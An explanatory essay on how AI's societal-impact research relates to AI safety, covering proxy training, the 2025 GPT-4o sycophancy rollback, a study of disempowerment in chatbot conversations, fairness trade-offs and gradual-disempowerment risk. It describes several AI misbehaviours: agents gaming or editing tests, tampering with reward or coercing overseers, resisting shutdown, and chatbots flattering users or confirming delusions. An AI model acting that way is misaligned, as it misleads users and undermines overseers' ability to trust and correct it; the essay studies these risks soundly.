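# The societal impact of AI and the field of AI safety: how the two are related and whether they compete

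## What do "societal impact" and "AI safety" mean, and why are they studied by different people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science of building machines that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, recognising a face or driving a car. Two groups of researchers study the problems these machines may cause. Societal impact researchers study how AI affects work, rights, politics and daily life. AI safety researchers try to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially disasters and the loss of human control. Both groups want AI to be good for people, but they come from different disciplines, publish in different places and have argued in public, most loudly in 2023, over which problems deserve attention first.

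### The basic terms

*Societal impact* means the effects of AI on groups and institutions, good or bad. The usual example is automation. When software takes over office work, some workers lose wages while the owners of the software gain. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) warned in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that the resulting gap may run along lines of race, class and gender. Earlier diagnosis of disease is also a societal impact. The term names a subject rather than a field, since economists, lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists all work on it.

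*AI ethics* is a field, or at least a research tradition, concerned with fairness, accountability, transparency and justice in AI systems, mostly those already in use. An early example is a paper by Till Speicher and colleagues on the potential for discrimination in online targeted advertising, from PMLR's *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (2018). The worry is that a job advertisement, for example, might reach men but never women.

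*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Russell and his co-authors use a textbook example to show how this fails. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and that can empty its own container, will dump the dirt and clean it up again forever. It follows the instruction exactly but leaves the floor dirty, so the instruction should have been to keep the floor clean. People agree on that goal, but for larger tasks they dispute whose intentions should count. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) adds that it is unclear whether a system should follow people's goals, interests or stated preferences, which can differ.

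*Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death. One example is a terrorist group building a biological weapon with an AI system's help. *Existential risk* is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes the standard existential case, in which an AI system that is more capable than people and has goals that conflict with human values takes over the world and possibly exterminates its inhabitants.

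*AI safety*, the hardest of these terms to define, is roughly the field that studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. One example is research on "debate", a way of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. The system gives an answer, a second system (often a copy of the first) argues against it, and a human judges the exchange. Researchers hope that a person who could not check the answer alone can still tell which side won the argument.

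Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish two conceptions of AI safety in use, which differ in the harms they cover. The broad conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so a study of biased hiring software qualifies as much as a study of rogue machines. The narrow conception includes only or mainly research on catastrophes from future systems. They find that researchers often endorse the broad conception but follow the narrow one in their work. They note that even the Wikipedia article on AI safety opens with harmful consequences in general, then singles out existential risk.

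Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad conception, partly because the boundaries of a field affect whom policymakers listen to and which projects get priority. On the broad conception, any competition between work on bias and work on loss of control is over priorities within one field, while on the narrow conception it is between two fields. Even the broad conception doesn't cover all research on societal impact, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who holds power legitimately and what justice people are owed after a harm, as well as work on the good that AI might do.

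### Two lineages

Both fields have older roots, but according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), they took shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to use AI systems in practice.

The ideas behind AI safety go back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 predicted an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that after early hopes of human-level machines failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical programs, and speculation about the far future became somewhat disreputable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the question again, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) drew a burst of serious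 attention to it.

They worried that a system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't complete the task once it is off. It would also have a reason to gather resources, which help with almost any task. If its goal is slightly wrong, as with the vacuum cleaner, a very capable system might therefore resist the people who try to correct it. Even a machine without malice could behave this way, but it would have to be far more capable and independent than any that existed when Yudkowsky and Bostrom were writing. Critics at the time found that premise too speculative to work on.

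Technical agendas turned the philosophy into research problems. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, give the central place to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which set out five:

- side effects, or damage a system does on the way to its goal;
- reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the job;
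- scalable oversight, or supervising work that people cannot check in full;
- safe exploration, or learning by trial without disastrous errors;
- distributional shift, where a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on.

A community grew up around these problems, with strong ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the community recruited people and spread its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Much of this happened outside universities. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) observe that AI safety still has no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to it, and that its newest work often appears as preprints and blog posts.

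AI ethics grew out of different fields, which Roytburg and Miller identify as critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other. Concern for civil rights gave the work much of its urgency. In 2016 journalists reported that racial bias in software used to evaluate people accused of crimes in the United States had led to harsher sentences for African Americans, and the AI researcher Kate Crawford wrote about the case in *The New York Times*.

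Two academic conferences on the subject began in February 2018. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) opened in New Orleans, and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT, then called FAT*) followed three weeks later at New York University's law school. FAccT had grown out of smaller workshops, and its organisers expected over 450 people (FAccT, 2018).

Different people study the two partly because of their training. Philosophers, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers built AI safety, while social scientists, lawyers and a different set of computer scientists built much of the research on societal impact. The two fields also explain failure differently. Roytburg and Miller write that a safety researcher tends to see a badly specified objective, where an ethics researcher sees a system of people and machines that reproduces old inequalities. A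 better objective may fix the first problem, but for the second, ethics researchers look to regulation and to giving the people affected a say.

Baum adds that the two sides start from different places. Many who worry about far-future AI begin with the moral view that future lives count as much as present ones, and come to AI because it might affect so many of those lives. Their opponents begin with existing AI systems and ask what these do to people. Baum notes the irony that a principle of equality underlies both opposition to racial bias and the readiness to rank such bias below the fate of future generations. Moral principles probably do not fully explain the divide, however. Bristow and colleagues put more weight on a factual disagreement over how likely it is that people will ever lose control of an AI system.

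By 2025, research on societal impact and AI safety was clearly divided. Roytburg and Miller found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other.

### One letter for both

In January 2015, a single open letter covered both sets of concerns. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, circulated *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories asked for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and said that such research must draw on economics, law and philosophy as well as computer science. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge reported more than 70 signatures by 11 January in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The count later passed 11,000.

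The attached list of priorities, which Russell and colleagues wrote, opens with questions about the labour market, including when machines will take over which jobs, what will happen to wages, and whether a basic income would help. It then covers autonomous weapons, privacy, and liability for self-driving cars. Later pages deal with machines that rewrite themselves, machines that resist being shut down, and the difficulty of giving a powerful system human values. Both halves use the same four technical headings: verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control. The list thus treats controlling a self-driving car and controlling a superhuman machine as easier and harder versions of the same problem.

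Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed the letter, as did Erik Brynjolfsson, who studies the digital economy, and Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who argued in print the next year that superhuman AI was no threat. The letter brought the two topics together, but it did much less to bring together the communities that study them. The prominent signatories on the institute's page are mainly computer scientists, with some philosophers, physicists and entrepreneurs, and none is listed there as representing a civil rights organisation.

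The first AIES conference came closer to doing that. Its call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, invited work on "Controlling AI" and "Human-level AI" alongside fairness, the workforce and "Societal impact of AI". AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute among the sponsors. An opening panel discussed superhuman intelligence. The next day, a session on value alignment came directly before one on bias and fairness, and Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union spoke in the afternoon. Researchers now treat AIES as one of the two main venues of AI ethics, so the origins of the two camps were not entirely separate.

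### "Near-term" and "long-term"

Russell and colleagues had sorted their priorities into "short-term" and "long-term", and for some years people usually used labels like these to tell the two groups apart. Baum called those who wanted to focus on existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who wanted to focus on AI that might one day transform the world "futurists". Crawford wrote in 2016 that talk of an existential threat distracted from discrimination that algorithms were already causing, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum thought the dispute between the two groups was wasteful, since many on both sides cared about AI's effects on society. He proposed instead distinguishing people who develop AI for society's benefit from people who pursue it for its intellectual interest.

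Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went after the labels themselves. They found that writers used the two words for at least four separate questions:

| What differs | "Near-term" suggests | "Long-term" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| How advanced the system is | today's AI | much more capable AI |
| When the impact occurs | now or soon | far in the future |
| How certain the claim is | well understood | speculative |
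| How large the stakes are | any scale | extreme |

The answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. For example, algorithms in use today could entrench an inequality for generations, so present technology would have very distant consequences. Neither label fits that case, and Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting such cases as a result. Each question also has intermediate answers, and Prunkl and Whittlestone wanted more work on how existing trends would affect whole sectors within five or ten years.

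The labels also led people to misread each other. Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and took this as a reply to Bostrom, who had not claimed it was near. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, their real disagreement was over whether work on the problem today was important and likely to help. Clearer words would not have settled that disagreement. Prunkl and Whittlestone concede that preferring well-understood problems conflicts with preferring those with the largest stakes, and that this tension may be central to the divide.

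The older labels "near-term" and "long-term" now look odd. In 2024, Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" because forecasts of transformative AI, which people had measured in decades as late as 2021, were now often under ten years. Bristow and colleagues object that "near-term" is wrong for bias and inequality, which will not go away soon, and faintly insulting to those who study them. They also doubt the terms "ethics" and "safety", since concern for future generations is itself an ethical position and biased policing is a matter of safety for the people it affects.

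### Accidents, misuse and structure

It is more useful to divide AI risks by how the harm comes about. By 2019 analysts commonly sorted them into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where a person uses a system unethically. A crash caused by a self-driving car misreading the road is an accident, while a faked video made to disrupt politics is misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They added *structure*, meaning the ways a technology changes the situation and incentives people face.

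Their example is the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The trains may have helped to bring on the war even though they worked properly and nobody misused them. As a rough test, a risk has a structural cause if better behaviour by one careless engineer or one malicious user would leave the risk about the same.

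Many of the best-known societal effects are structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe put job displacement in this category because AI may steadily increase firms' incentive to replace workers with machines. Monopoly is also structural if AI favours companies that are already large, and so is the erosion of privacy as personal data become easier to collect and sell. However, Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention algorithmic bias as an accident, and political deepfakes are misuse.

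Catastrophes also fall into each of these categories. A misaligned system that escaped human control would be an accident by this definition, and a terrorist's weapon would be misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main structural example is nuclear war. If AI let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its ability to strike back and so escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

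The categories also overlap. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a person. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Better sensors would not have removed that pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed regulation and legal liability that apply to every competitor, and they drew the same lesson for military AI, where no authority stands above the competing states.

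## Do present harms and feared catastrophes come from the same technical failures?

Some present harms and feared catastrophes do come from the same technical failure. Engineers usually can't measure what they want from an AI system, so they train it on something they can measure, and the system gets good at that instead. This failure helps explain why chatbots flatter their users, and many scenarios in which people lose control of a machine start with it. But plenty of societal harms come from systems that do just what their owners want.

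### Training on a stand-in

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to give true and useful answers. Nobody can check millions of answers for truth, but users will press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so the company uses their approval as a stand-in for quality.

OpenAI's post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such feedback enters training. The model writes answers to a question, and one or more *reward signals* score each answer. Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

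Now suppose that the model can answer a certain kind of question in two ways. These numbers are made up:

| | Wins approval | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer | 70% | 40% |
| Candid answer | 60% | 90% |

Over 1,000 questions, flattery gets 700 approvals and candour gets 600. If approval is the only reward signal, training makes flattery more likely. If the model flatters in a share *x* of cases, its approval rate is 0.6 + 0.1*x* and its accuracy is 0.9 − 0.5*x*. Approval is highest at *x* = 1, where the model always flatters and accuracy is lowest. As the model went from never flattering to always flattering, the company would see approval rise from 60% to 70% while accuracy, which it isn't measuring, fell from 90% to 40%.

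People mostly prefer correct answers, so their approval may correlate quite well with accuracy across all the answers a chatbot might give. But training reinforces whichever answers score highest, including false ones that people approve of. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The company could add a second reward for correctness, on questions where somebody can check the answer. If correctness gets a weight *w* and approval gets the rest, flattery scores 0.7(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* and candour scores 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*. In this example, candour scores higher once *w* is above one sixth. A company can therefore also tip a candid model into flattery by giving approval more weight, without anyone deciding that the model should flatter.

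The same thing can happen to an autonomous agent, meaning a program that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. For example, a developer might grade a software-repair agent with automated tests, as a stand-in for whether the software works. A real repair of a hard bug might pass the tests 80% of the time, while code that detects the tests and returns the expected results might pass 99% of the time without fixing the bug. Training on test results favours the second kind of code for the same reason that training on approval favours flattery.

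An agent may also be able to interfere with whatever grades it, for example by editing the file that contains the tests, which raises the worry about control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that some physical object, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, always has to compute the reward, and that an agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with it. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

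### The five problems of 2016

Amodei and colleagues, writing six years before ChatGPT appeared, illustrated their five problems with a robot that cleans offices. They mostly left superintelligent machines aside because they thought such extreme scenarios led to needlessly speculative arguments. They also presented accidents as one of AI's societal impacts, alongside privacy, fairness, security and economic effects, and expected work on these topics to overlap with theirs. In this early technical agenda for AI safety, at least as written, they treated the separation from other work on societal impact as a division of labour.

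Two of the five problems, side effects and reward hacking, arise when the designer specifies the wrong objective. A robot that earns a reward only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but can't list everything else the robot shouldn't break. Penalising all change doesn't work well either, since the robot would then resist changes that other people make. The designer wants the robot to avoid harming anyone else's interests. Amodei and colleagues compare this to avoiding negative externalities, the economist's term for costs that fall on third parties, such as pollution.

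Their example of reward hacking in a system already in use was online advertising. A program that uses clicks to find useful advertisements, and shows popular ones in larger type, makes them even more popular. A short burst of clicks can therefore make an advertisement permanently dominant, and by then clicks are a poor measure of usefulness.

The third problem, scalable oversight, is closest to the chatbot case. Ideally, the robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. In practice, the designer might settle for whether the user looks happy on walking in, which is about as quick a judgement as pressing a thumbs-up button. Amodei and colleagues suggested combining many quick judgements with a few careful ones, so that the system learns when the quick ones can be trusted. A robot that swept dirt under the rug would please the user at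 first glance but fail the careful inspection.

The last two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, concern the learning process. A robot that explores safely can try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from, is probably the clearest case of a fault that matters to both fields. In 2016, speech recognition systems that had learned from clean recordings did badly on noisy or accented speech, and were often confident in their mistakes. This treats speakers with strong accents unequally. The same misplaced confidence could lead a system that manages a power grid to overload it.

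Amodei and colleagues argued that bad objectives have general causes, such as goals that a system can observe only in part, and can't be blamed simply on careless designers. If they are right, a remedy that works on a flattering chatbot may also help with a far more capable agent, and work on present harms is practice for preventing worse ones. If the causes aren't general, the two kinds of harm have little in common beyond how they are described. Amodei and colleagues had little evidence either way, and mostly proposed experiments in toy environments.

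*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used their list to explain what could go wrong. It also noted that a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and colleagues had widened safety to include monitoring and systemic effects.

### ChatGPT becomes a flatterer

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, *Fortune*, 2025).

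OpenAI's explanation is close to the made-up example above. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the example, this would mean *w* fell too low. This is the company's own early diagnosis, and it did not describe any experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of users could sometimes make the flattery worse.

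Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just used to train the model, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on that part of the trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to back them up. It went with the users' ratings and later called this the wrong decision.

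The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. For its most advanced models, the company also checked whether they could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It was researching emotional reliance, but this wasn't yet part of the release process. Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality, including deception, as reasons to stop a launch. The same review would thus cover flattery, which many people would consider a consumer complaint, and deception, a central worry in AI safety.

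This episode is good evidence that training on a stand-in can go wrong in a widely used product, even at a company that had discussed the risk. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control, because OpenAI noticed the problem within days and needed about 24 hours to restore the old model. In the scenarios that safety researchers fear most, people notice too late or the system prevents them from switching it off.

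### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how often chatbots lead people astray, which the ChatGPT episode doesn't show. They used about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers count a person as *disempowered* in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentic, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone might be deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the environment when they don't really see it that way, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

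A transcript rarely reveals what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives these rates for the severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Rate |
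|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user hands over moral judgement altogether | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user lets the chatbot make many decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

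Claude most often put users' beliefs at risk by flattering them, and rarely by inventing things outright. In one group of conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude called ordinary events proof, with words like "CONFIRMED". The researchers found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In a further 0.018%, the signs concerned actions, such as sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, since many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice won't go back and tell it.

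Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as the flattery example would predict. Ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values. This suggests that asking users for ratings later, once they know how things turned out, would give a better training signal. It wouldn't fix everything, because users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly.

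Another of their experiments supports this simple explanation less well. Companies often train a *preference model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use it to score a chatbot's answers. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from a chatbot, collected 32 replies to each, and used a standard preference model to pick the best from increasingly large batches. If the model tended to give disempowering replies higher scores, their share among the replies it picked should have risen with batch size, but it hardly changed. Companies can apparently build a stand-in that is better than raw approval, though this one did little to discourage the behaviour.

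The exact rates warrant caution because they come from one company's product and an AI model rated the conversations. Its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-step scale. The study also assessed each conversation separately, so it couldn't follow anyone over months.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Among conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although Anthropic reports that its successive models became less sycophantic. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient, because users often ask for the verdicts and scripts that put them at risk. Sharma and colleagues also see a possible link to gradual disempowerment,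 in which humanity loses influence to AI.

### Testing at three levels

Testing a chatbot alone can miss harm that arises from its interaction with a user. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed testing at three levels, an idea taken from safety engineering. Engineers used to check the parts of a system one by one, which suited hazardous materials in closed settings, but it fails where people and software interact freely.

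Misinformation is their main example. At the level of *capability*, researchers measure how often a model produces false statements. At the level of *human interaction*, they study whether people believe those statements, which depends on who is reading and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. At the level of *systemic impact*, they study the effects on public knowledge and trust in the media, which depend partly on whether a country has institutions that check facts. A model could produce false statements equally often in two countries and cause much more damage in one of them.

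When Weidinger and colleagues collected the existing tests of social and ethical risks in October 2023, most were at the first level. Three quarters of the tests covered only text, and none covered video. Even popular topics had large gaps. The researchers found 83 tests of how models represent social groups, but those that looked for bias mostly covered gender or skin colour and neglected age, religion, disability and class.

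In the case of OpenAI's problem in 2025, the company's automated tests were at the first level. Its trial with users reached the second, but measured whether people liked the model, not how it affected them. The study of Claude conversations is much closer to what the second level requires, as are some recent experiments with volunteers. Sharma and colleagues cite one by Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Researchers in neighbouring fields have also taken up the three levels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), for example, uses them to discuss what to do when the people who label data for language models disagree.

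The third level remains the hardest. An effect may be too small to detect in any one user and still matter across a population, and establishing it may take years. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of social media and eating disorders among teenagers, a link people suspected long before there was evidence for it.

Goodhart's law applies to the tests too. If a developer runs the same safety test every week, improving the score becomes a goal in itself, and the score measures safety less and less well. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers. They hoped their framework would help the two research communities coordinate, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have since found several research problems that the two share. A model might produce a stereotype or a recipe for a biological weapon, and in both cases the harm depends on who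 receives the output and what protections exist around them.

### When the system does what its owner wants

Better training can't prevent a harm that the owner of a system intends or accepts. A publisher that replaces illustrators with an image generator may get exactly the pictures it asked for, and the illustrators still lose their income. A voice-cloning tool can work correctly when a fraudster uses it to rob someone's parents. The same is true of catastrophic misuse, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon.

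Fairness shows the limit most precisely, because some disagreements about it would remain even if everyone had good intentions and accurate data. One example is software that predicts which defendants will commit another crime, like the American software that journalists criticised in 2016. Part of the trouble with such software may well be that it uses arrests as a stand-in for crimes, because courts have records of arrests rather than of crimes. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, the records will make its residents look more dangerous than they are, though better data would help with that.

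The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova identified a different problem, which better data would not remove. It involves four quantities for any group of defendants:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share who will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people flagged among those who will not reoffend.

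The software correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share who will not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that the software treats two groups equally in two respects. In both, 80% of the people it flags do reoffend (PPV = 0.8), and it misses 20% of reoffenders (FNR = 0.2). The base rate is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers come out as follows:

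| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| False flags | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Among people who will never commit another crime, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Many people would call that unfair, even though the flag meets another common standard of fairness by meaning the same thing in both groups.

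The court can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. To bring group A down to 5% while keeping flags equally reliable, the software would have to miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders in that group. To bring group B up to 20% while still catching the same share of reoffenders, it would have to wrongly flag 160 people in that group, and only half of its flags there would be right. More accurate software shrinks the gap, but as long as the base rates differ, useful software that makes any false flags can't make all three measures equal across the groups.

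An engineer can train the software to follow whichever rule the court picks, and alignment research may help ensure that it does, but somebody still has to pick the rule. One could ask the system to work out what people prefer, but defendants, judges and victims of crime are likely to prefer different things, and any method of combining their views gives some of them more weight than others. Weidinger and colleagues similarly argue that, for every safety test, someone must decide what counts as safe enough. They argue that such thresholds are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies, or deliberation that includes the people the system affects.

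## Can ordinary societal effects add up to a catastrophe?

Ordinary societal effects could in principle add up to a catastrophe, and researchers have described two ways this might happen. In one, many separate harms weaken a society until a shock causes it to collapse. In the other, AI takes over most of the work people do, and institutions that no longer need people gradually stop serving them. Nobody has observed either process in full, and critics doubt that people would let either one continue.

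### Sudden and slow catastrophes

Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden disaster. In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of risk *decisive* and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken a society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

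A decisive catastrophe starts with a single AI system that affects every part of society, while an accumulative one starts with many systems that each damage one part, such as the labour market or the news. The damage in one part then makes the others worse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos are so common that public debate has almost broken down, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust their governments or each other, so countries can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts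 grow into larger wars.

Researchers on societal impact already study most of the background conditions in this scenario. The attack is different, since blackouts on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. The scenario therefore supports a fairly narrow claim, that societal damage can determine whether the world recovers from a disaster.

A toy model shows how this could work. Kasirzadeh gives no equations, and the numbers here are made up. Let *D* be the damage to a society's institutions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each year AI adds some new damage, and people repair

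0.4 × *D* × (1 − *D*/100)

points of the old. People repair more when more is broken, which is why the formula multiplies by *D*. But broken institutions are worse at repairing things, which is why it also multiplies by the bracket. Repair peaks at 10 points a year, when *D* is 50.

Damage holds steady when repair equals new damage. With 6.4 points of new damage a year, that happens at damage levels of 20 and 80. If damage starts below 80, it moves toward 20. Above 80, repair can't keep up and damage keeps growing.

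| New damage per year | Damage settles at | Sudden shock that causes collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | 20 | more than 60 points |
| 8.4 | 30 | more than 40 points |
| 9.6 | 40 | more than 20 points |
| above 10 | never settles | none needed |

Going from 6.4 to 9.6 might take only three or four extra harms of about one point each. The society would still look stable, but a shock a third as large as was needed before could now destroy it.

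This result depends on the assumption that damage weakens repair. If people always repaired 40% of the damage, 9.6 new points a year would leave the society at 24 points, and it would recover from any shock. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to build proper simulations. Until someone fits a simulation to data, nobody can say how close a real society is to a tipping point, or whether it has one.

### Earlier versions of the idea

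In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had argued more modestly that already documented effects of AI, especially on the balance of power and the information people rely on, could raise the risk from other sources, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. A risk factor makes a disaster more likely without causing it alone, as high blood pressure does with strokes. For example, even with AI no more advanced than today's, leaders in a nuclear crisis have less time to think if they must first work out whether a video of a missile launch is real.

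Others had described people losing control slowly. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano thought a sudden takeover unlikely and worried that machine learning would make society much better at getting "what we can measure". This is the problem of training an AI on a stand-in for what we want, but across a whole society. For example, a government might reduce reported crime while actual crime rose.

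In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) imagined companies that automate to move faster, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those are fast too. Eventually these companies can sustain one another without human workers or customers. They then have no commercial reason to protect people, and their activities become harmful.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) turned these worries into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and later published a version at a major machine-learning conference as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by asking why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Another is that institutions can't function without people's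 work and cooperation, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason is easy to overlook because institutions have always depended on people.

The paper's economic example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because somebody needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. If AI does the work, by default that money goes to people other than workers, and companies produce for whoever has it.

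Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI might do that other work as well. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will be slower than its rivals. Companies can copy a trained model in minutes, but not an experienced accountant. They also face payroll taxes and safety rules when they employ people, and most of these don't apply to software. If students expect a profession to disappear, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate.

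Culture has also depended on people, because ideas have needed human minds to spread. An idea that ruins the people who hold it therefore tends to die out with them, as can happen when a sect starves its members. Once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without healthy people to pass it on.

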